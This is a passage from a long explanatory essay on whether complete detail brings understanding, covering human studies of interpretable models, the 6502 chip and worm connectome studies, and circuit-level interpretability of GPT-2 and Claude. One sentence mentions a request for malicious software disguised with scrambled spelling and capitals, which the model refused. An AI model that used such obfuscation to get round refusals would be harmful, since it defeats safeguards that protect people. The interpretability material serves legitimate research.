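None of the additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. They also excluded more than half of the recruits, which left people who were fairly good at the task. The longest lists had only ten rules, and a reader who faces ten thousand can't make up for the length by taking a few more seconds.

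### Predicting apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a slower reader might still make better decisions, using four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a statistical model that multiplied some of each apartment's features by fixed numbers and added the results.

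Some participants had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one that used eight, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Half of each group could see the model's workings, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and with one exception the two models predicted the same price, so that only the presentation differed.

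The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

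People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though most participants would have done better by copying the model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the workings of either model stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who didn't.

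A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions, and their own estimates of ordinary apartments had the largest errors. They had received the most information of anyone. (The researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.)

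The next two experiments tested why people who saw the workings corrected fewer mistakes. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they encountered the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people who saw the workings again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but there was no significant difference among those who saw the warning.

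Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload. "Overload" may be too strong a word, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, whose short formula is easy to hold in memory. The formula could still have drawn participants' attention away from the apartment and towards the arithmetic, which would explain why a brief warning was enough to draw it back.

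The people who saw the workings had everything the others had, plus a true formula, yet they did worse on the strangest apartment. True detail can therefore leave a real reader worse off, at least for one task. This conflicts with the theory of usable information, which assumes that a reader can ignore data without penalty.

The same detail was valuable to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who were looking for the model's weak points, while the participants were trying to estimate a price. The researchers had looked at the model's workings and noticed the large number attached to bathrooms, so they knew that an apartment with too many bathrooms would mislead it. Fuller explanations have also helped ordinary users in other settings. Lage and colleagues cite a small 2013 study in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of a recommendation system they explained to people. Kulesza's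 team found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked.

All four apartment experiments used laypeople, one kind of decision and a model simple enough to work through with a pocket calculator. They are evidence about how attention works when people use a formula, but much weaker evidence about explanations of a large language model, which is too large to show on a screen.

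### Liking an explanation and using it

In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The difference didn't recur in the second experiment, and even in the first, the more confident group didn't follow the model any more closely. People's reports about an explanation can differ from how they use it, and many psychological studies of detail measure only the reports.

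Early laboratory studies found that people prefer simple explanations. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* describes the objection that these studies used contrived cases unlike ordinary life, such as one about aliens. To test this, psychologists asked people to rate answers to real questions, such as why China's population hadn't fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and richer couples could afford the fine. A third joined the two. Ninety people rated answers to six such questions, and for all six the joined answer had a higher average rating than the two short ones.

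This result fits Bradley's view that adding information makes an explanation better, but the participants only gave ratings and were not asked to predict what would happen if China dropped the fine. They also had no way to check the causes they read about. The second answer implied a falling death rate, but China's death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

People also like precise detail that makes no difference to the event. In another experiment, 61 people read an invented news report about a landslide and rated several explanations of it. They preferred one that gave the slope as 37 degrees and the plant cover as 13 per cent to one that mentioned only a steep slope and sparse vegetation. Adding irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the soil, didn't significantly lower the ratings, although they said these facts had hardly contributed to the landslide. With shorter explanations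 of everyday events, irrelevant facts did lower the ratings, but people still preferred exact figures. Strevens's procedure would remove those figures. His theory is about which details make a difference to an event, so people's tastes don't refute it, but a writer who followed it would probably disappoint some readers.

The feeling that an explanation is complete is no better as a guide. Korman and Khemlani report that people who rate an explanation as incomplete also tend to rate it as poor, with a correlation of −0.65 in one set of everyday explanations. But they point out that an incomplete explanation can still be good. Some astronomers explain a wobble in the solar system by an unseen ninth planet, which accounts for many observations although nobody knows what the planet is made of. Korman and Khemlani also describe a 1986 study by Naomi Miyake, in which people explaining how a sewing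 machine works went back and forth between feeling that they understood it and feeling that something was missing.

People's confidence in what they already understand is unreliable too. *The illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one can explain how something works in more depth than one really can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002, in a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes:

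1. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work.
3. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to write an explanation. They had overestimated it more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found that children and experts also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms.

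Part of the illusion may come from misunderstanding the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. In van Fraassen's terms, people who rate their understanding by how well they can operate a device are answering a question with a different relevance relation.

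Another cause might matter more for anyone who owns a complete account. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay from April 2026, people may count as knowledge whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and the illusion will grow as access becomes easier. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result. If it is right, somebody with the ideal text of the house fire on the shelf might feel that they understood the fire without having read it.

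Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientists should expect this, because only a being like Laplace's intellect could understand a phenomenon completely. He recommends treating every explanation as provisional and using methods that expose its gaps, such as writing down predictions before collecting data. Rozenblit and Keil's participants similarly discovered gaps in their understanding when they had to produce an explanation instead of judging whether they could.

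### A chip whose every transistor is known

Scientists have far more training than the people in these experiments, but they can also have trouble with full detail. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal the workings of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the surface through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connect. That team also built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and they could change anything they liked.

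They could judge the results because engineers already understand the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and fetches the next. One unit does the arithmetic using adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would produce a description like this.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. They then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

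| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Each of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game when broken does a small part of a simple job, such as adding two numbers, which any program might need. A neuroscientist might conclude from the result that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Suppose that one game has to add 1 and 1 in binary when it starts, which produces a carry, while the other two only add 1 and 0. Breaking a transistor that handles the carry then stops only the first game, but any other program that needed the carry, such as one for calculating wages, would fail too.

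The result of each removal is still true. If someone asks why Donkey Kong failed to start rather than starting as usual, "because that transistor was stuck" cites something that made the difference, and it would satisfy Lipton and Woodward. It misleads only when people take it as the answer to a different question, which is what the transistor does when it works.

Other methods produced similar results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording display was directly involved in setting it. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A method that looks for a few underlying signals in all the activity found six, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But Jonas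 and Kording recognised these by comparing them with 25 signals they already knew, which somebody with only the recordings could not have done.

The simulation was close to a complete account of the chip at the level of transistors, and the researchers investigated it much as they would have the chip itself, by breaking parts and recording what happened. As with the table of switch settings, the account made each step easier and cleaner but didn't reduce the number of steps. Removing each transistor in turn, for each of three games, takes 10,530 runs. Doing the same for every pair would take about 18.5 million, and some functions might show up only when two parts fail together.

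Jonas and Kording tested particular methods, and they used them on unsuitable tasks. Starting a video game involves many operations at once, so a failure reveals little about which one went wrong. They say the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They could also have started from the theory that a processor has adders and searched the wiring diagram for them. An engineer with that theory could find them there. They conclude that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking". The study is good evidence that complete data is not enough for a reader with the wrong questions, but it is not evidence that a reader with the right questions would gain nothing from the data.

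"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" warns against applying its result too readily to brains, which differ from processors in many ways. But in some respects the chip should have been easier to understand, because it has only one type of transistor and no randomness, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neurons.

### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a nearly complete diagram of how these neurons connect. They had cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each nerve fibre from one picture to the next. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses (where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another), about 600 direct electrical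 connections between neurons, and about 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

The wiring diagram soon helped to explain some of the worm's behaviour. A worm backs away when something touches its head and moves forward when something touches its tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and his colleagues, including several of those who made the diagram, used it to trace the routes from six touch-sensitive neurons, through five pairs of intermediate ones, to the neurons that drive the muscles. They then killed selected cells with a laser and watched how the worms responded to touch. The 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs, far too many to destroy each in turn, and the diagram reduced these to a short list of candidates. For this question, starting with the diagram took much less work than investigating the worm from scratch, although the laser experiments were still needed to show which routes the worm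 uses.

However, nobody has been able to work out the worm's whole behaviour from the diagram. It shows where neurons connect, but for most connections it doesn't show whether a signal excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. Nor does it show how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Jonas and Kording mention the same gap in brain maps generally. They could simulate the chip from its wiring because they knew exactly how a transistor turns inputs into outputs, but nobody knows this for every neuron.

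In 2023, Francesco Randi and his colleagues measured some of what was missing. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release *neuropeptides*, small molecules that drift to other cells and can affect neurons with no wired connection to the one that released them. The measured responses also predicted neural activity in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

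Individual worms differ, too. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and his colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of various ages and found that each was partly unique. White's team had combined images from several animals, so their diagram doesn't describe any single worm exactly.

The worm therefore doesn't prove that complete information fails to bring understanding. The scientists who studied its wiring lacked many of the facts about the worm, whereas Jonas and Kording had all the facts about the chip's transistors but no suitable questions. Nobody has all the facts about the worm yet, so we can't tell whether they would be enough to understand it.

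Randi's measurements, like the index for the box of switches, help only with the questions they were made to answer. They show the effect of activating one neuron at a time, so they don't directly show what happens when three are activated together. The worm's 302 neurons form about 4.5 million groups of three.

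## Explaining part of a neural network: what circuits leave out

Scientists still lack many of the facts about the worm, but anyone with a trained neural network on their computer has nearly all the facts about how it turns an input into an output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that even a description this complete doesn't amount to understanding.

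A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn how the code works. The trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those weights and the arithmetic that uses them.

They think understanding requires a compact description, as far as anyone can tell so far. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter. Knowledge of everyday objects seems similar. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that recognises balloons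 can't easily avoid storing many of them.

Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose describing how the network came about, by giving its architecture (how the units connect), its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). The description refers to the training data without trying to summarise them. Researchers can use this description to build new networks and to predict what some changes would do.

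The recipe helps explain why networks trained in this way learn to recognise cats, but it is much less useful for explaining why this network labelled this photograph a cat rather than a dog. In principle, the recipe, the data and the random starting weights together determine the trained network, much as the rule and starting grid of Dennett's Game of Life determine its chess moves. But to answer the second question from them, a reader would have to train the network and then investigate it.

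Some networks do have compact descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to track it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to handle new ones, typically as its internal complexity falls. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is also about describing everything a network does. A narrower question may have a short answer even when the whole network has no short description.

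### Why "Mary" rather than "John"

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Its 12 layers update these lists in turn. Each layer has 12 *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a group of simple units that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities.

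Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of cases.

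The researchers made all the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name appears twice in such a sentence, so there is no single right answer. Working backwards from the output, they then replaced what one head sent to a later part of the model with what it would have sent for the comparison sentence. If the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that head mattered.

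The circuit they found works in three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The circuit also includes heads that assist or partly oppose these steps, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. That is 18 per cent of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token, which makes the figure 1.1 per cent.

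To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over altered sentences from the same template. These averages preserve what those sentences have in common, including the grammar and the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name rather than some other word. That omission matters because the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

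### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. The first, *faithfulness*, is whether it does the task about as well as the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same job, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would perform perfectly. GPT-2 small has something similar. Disabling all the heads that normally copy the name reduced performance by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over.

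They therefore also tested for *completeness*. If the researchers disable any set of the circuit's heads in both the circuit and the whole model, the two should still perform alike. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test one by one. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced only small differences. But when the researchers searched for the worst case one head at a time, they found sets that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score, so the circuit is clearly incomplete by their own standard.

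The third test, *minimality*, requires every head in the circuit to affect the score, at least when certain other heads are disabled. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1 per cent.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit with 13 heads and no backups. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, at least as close as the 26-head circuit did, so different circuits can pass the faithfulness test. Which circuit is the better explanation depends on the question. The backup heads hardly help explain why the model outputs "Mary" when everything is working, and Strevens's procedure would probably discard them, as it does the second ball flying towards the window. But they are needed to explain what would happen if other heads failed.

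"Complete" here means including every head that the model uses for this task. Even a circuit that passed the test perfectly would not explain how GPT-2 small translates a word or continues a recipe. It would also be far from complete in Railton's sense, because it would omit the details inside each head.

The circuit also omits the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. Disabling any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. They therefore help the model do the task, but the circuit doesn't show what they contribute.

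The narrow set of sentences hides other gaps. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating both names would confuse the model. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name, "John", 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences. Repeating "John" instead of "Mary" caused no such problem. This is good evidence that the circuit correctly describes the role of repetition. But the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the test without the circuit, and they don't fully understand what the heads do in the new passages.

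*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) runs GPT-2 small on the same task, reports that the model got 79.7 per cent of prompts right, and examines its activations for signs of the failures. The contrast is now between success and failure, and a circuit that explains why the model usually prefers "Mary" to "John" may not explain why it gets one sentence right and another wrong.

### Drawing a graph for one prompt

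An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, and so can a single neuron in an MLP. One suspected reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, try to get round this by describing the network in terms of different units. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Their method has seven steps:

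1. Train new units, called *features*, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training penalises having many features active at once.
2. Put the features in place of the MLPs. The result is a *replacement model*.
3. Choose one prompt. At each point where the features don't reproduce an MLP's output exactly, add the difference as an *error node*. Hold the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier token) at the values they had on this prompt.
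4. Draw an *attribution graph*, which connects the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the error nodes to the output. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
5. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and connections that have the least influence on the output.
6. Group similar features by hand into *supernodes*.
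7. Check the result by changing features in the original model.

The largest set of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. The team tested a replacement model for a smaller research model with 18 layers. With 10 million features, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence.

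After the third step, the outputs match those of the original exactly. This match isn't evidence that the features work like the original MLPs, because the error nodes correct whatever the features get wrong. A reader can't interpret an error node or trace it back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit for each step that features and tokens mostly account for. The *replacement score* counts only the influence on the output that starts from the prompt rather than from an error node. Suppose a graph is a chain of four steps and error nodes supply 10 per cent of the input to each. Every step is 90 per cent accounted for, but only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of the influence on the output comes from the prompt. In one of their examples, the completeness score is 0.80 and the replacement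 score is 0.61.

### Pruning and grouping

An unpruned graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves one connection in 500, at the cost of roughly 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Pruned nodes count as errors here:

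| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Larger graphs again have less error, but the gains shrink. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. The researchers say that they chose the default by hand and that it is arbitrary, so they have not measured how much extra effort from the reader a given reduction in error is worth. Pruned graphs for other prompts often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which the researchers consider too much to interpret at once.

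Grouping features shortens the graph further. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Three active features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge them by hand. Proportionality requires this step, which is like replacing scarlet and crimson with red. The researchers tried to automate it, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the claim they want to make.

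Their final diagrams also leave out parts that they call "boring" but necessary, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. This omission is reasonable if the question is why the model outputs 95 rather than 94 for the prompt "36+59=", since those features would be active either way. They may well explain why the model outputs a number. But the researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain, so the reader has to trust that the missing parts are the boring ones.

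The diagram for this sum shows three main routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The other two use the size of the numbers, one more roughly than the other, to estimate a total of around 92. Together the three give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, and the estimate of the total hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

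These experiments support the idea of separate routes for the final digit and the size of the total, but they are coarse. The team usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. When they made the same smaller changes in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. All the experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't show whether a change would have altered those patterns.

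### When the missing part is the answer

An attribution graph fits the question of how the model arrived at one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe several prompts for which the part the graph leaves out contains most of the answer.

The simplest omission involves attention. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this output, but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". The same problem arises when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because B was marked as the correct answer. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the attention patterns depend on that step and the method treats them as given.

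Error nodes can also hide an answer. When someone used a mixture of scrambled spelling and capital letters to ask for malicious software, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in other feature circuits. The interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

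An explanation sometimes depends on a feature that isn't active. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph shows only active features. Researchers found the inactive ones by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin. This is Lipton's method of looking for a difference, and it worked because the second prompt provided a foil, which a graph for a single prompt lacks.

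The features can also be at the wrong level of detail. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts. On another prompt, features that span several layers merged a chain of seven similar steps into one. This made the graph easier to read but hid an exchange between features for Copenhagen and features for Denmark, which may be how the original model works.

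Ameisen's team said its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The researchers made that judgement themselves, and they chose to present the successful cases. In a summary of the work, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Anthropic also says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of work. Ameisen and colleagues call their published explanations simplified stories of an already limited understanding.

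Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* independently tests circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already knew. The method found interesting structure with little guidance, but there were also hints that it may divide up the computation differently from the model.

### Circuit tracing in 2026

Researchers have since tried to reduce several of these losses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the model's own MLP neurons instead of trained features. Their main task is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parent is". In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, a circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfect on sentences they hadn't used to find it.

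Their tests resemble Wang's, but "completeness" means something different, and its best score is 0. Suppose the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points and has no preference when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the rest of the model gives 0.2 points without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A low score means little of the ability remains outside the circuit. On Ameisen's measure, a low score means error nodes supply much of the graph, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

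Using neurons avoids error nodes, since there is no imitation that could go wrong. Part of the earlier difficulty with neurons also seems to come from how researchers had measured them. Arora and colleagues recorded neurons before the MLP mixes their outputs, and this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller than recording them afterwards. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also supports using neurons. It finds that replacing MLPs with trained features changes a model's output substantially more than keeping only the MLPs' most active neurons.

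But most people couldn't use a list of 200 neurons as an explanation until somebody found out what the neurons respond to. The tracing method also treats attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to "parents" rather than to another noun.

*ADAG* (2026) automates the work that Ameisen's team did by hand. It starts from neuron circuits like Arora's, groups the neurons into supernodes and describes each supernode in plain English. This should save readers a lot of time if the descriptions are right, but even people can mislabel features in easy cases. In the study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5.

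Human experts still use their judgement to derive the final circuit in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to models that handle pictures as well as text. Graph size also remains a problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs don't fit well in computer memory, and then prunes the graph again for display.

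The omission of attention is perhaps the most important one to fix. The research group OpenMOSS has built what it calls complete replacement models, which also replace the attention heads with more readable units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a fairly small model. These graphs include information about why a unit attends to one token rather than another, which the "Aunt Sally" graph lacked.

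Progress on features looks slower. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. With a limit of 360 active features per token, the new design's replacement score is 0.04 higher than the closest alternative's, and its completeness score is 0.008 higher.

Other work extends the method to new systems, but the questions it answers remain narrow. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. One of its graphs explains why one feature was active at one layer, position and step. Explaining why the picture shows a dog rather than a wolf would require a great many of these graphs and a way of combining them.

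### Training a network to be easier to explain

All these methods shorten the explanation of an existing network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a reader to follow.

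They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well enough when they fixed everything outside it at its average value over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted the training text equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces two signals, one indicating where the opening quotation mark is and the other indicating whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. A programmer could easily write these steps by hand. Lillicrap and Kording wanted a description of whole networks that people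 could use to build them directly, and for this small task the circuit comes close to being such a description.

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. Even the full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than good performance on the original task, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error on text unlike their original examples.

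The circuit for quotation marks explains why this model writes a single mark rather than a double one. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 make little difference on the task, but they might matter in other text. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the training data. They also warn that setting discarded parts to their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

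For a model of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to interpret but the model less capable. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

An explanation can also describe the wrong network. Someone who wants to know how an existing dense model closes quotations can't assume that a specially trained sparse model does it the same way. The researchers therefore trained a sparse model together with a dense one, along with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to write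 a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an interpretation that is right for one task may be incomplete for another.

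Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people might need automated help to understand them. They also accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspected of networks that recognise balloons.

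## Judging explanations of learned models by what a reader can do with them

A copy of an entire network would pass the faithfulness test for circuits perfectly but explain nothing, so the test can't show whether an explanation helps a reader. Some researchers have proposed judging an explanation by how much work it saves, others by how it compares with a list of the qualities of good scientific theories, and others only by whether people can use it to get something done.

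### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network does its job. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

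The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. This *brute-force* proof requires no understanding of how the network works. It is like reading the whole table of switch settings, and a record of the arithmetic would be a complete account of the network's behaviour at the level of single numbers.

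The networks use a simple method. The attention head gives 50 about 3.4 times as much attention as 49, 49 about 3.4 times as much as 48, and so on, and it copies whatever it attends to. Given 20, 50, 30 and 10, it puts nearly all its attention on 50.

Facts like these allow shorter proofs. One relies on how the head mixes the numbers and on the fact that their order hardly matters. Roughly, if a network answers correctly when 50 appears with 20s and when 50 appears with 30s, it must also answer correctly when 50 appears with one 20 and one 30, as long as the last number (here 10) stays the same. The proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for that group.

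| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
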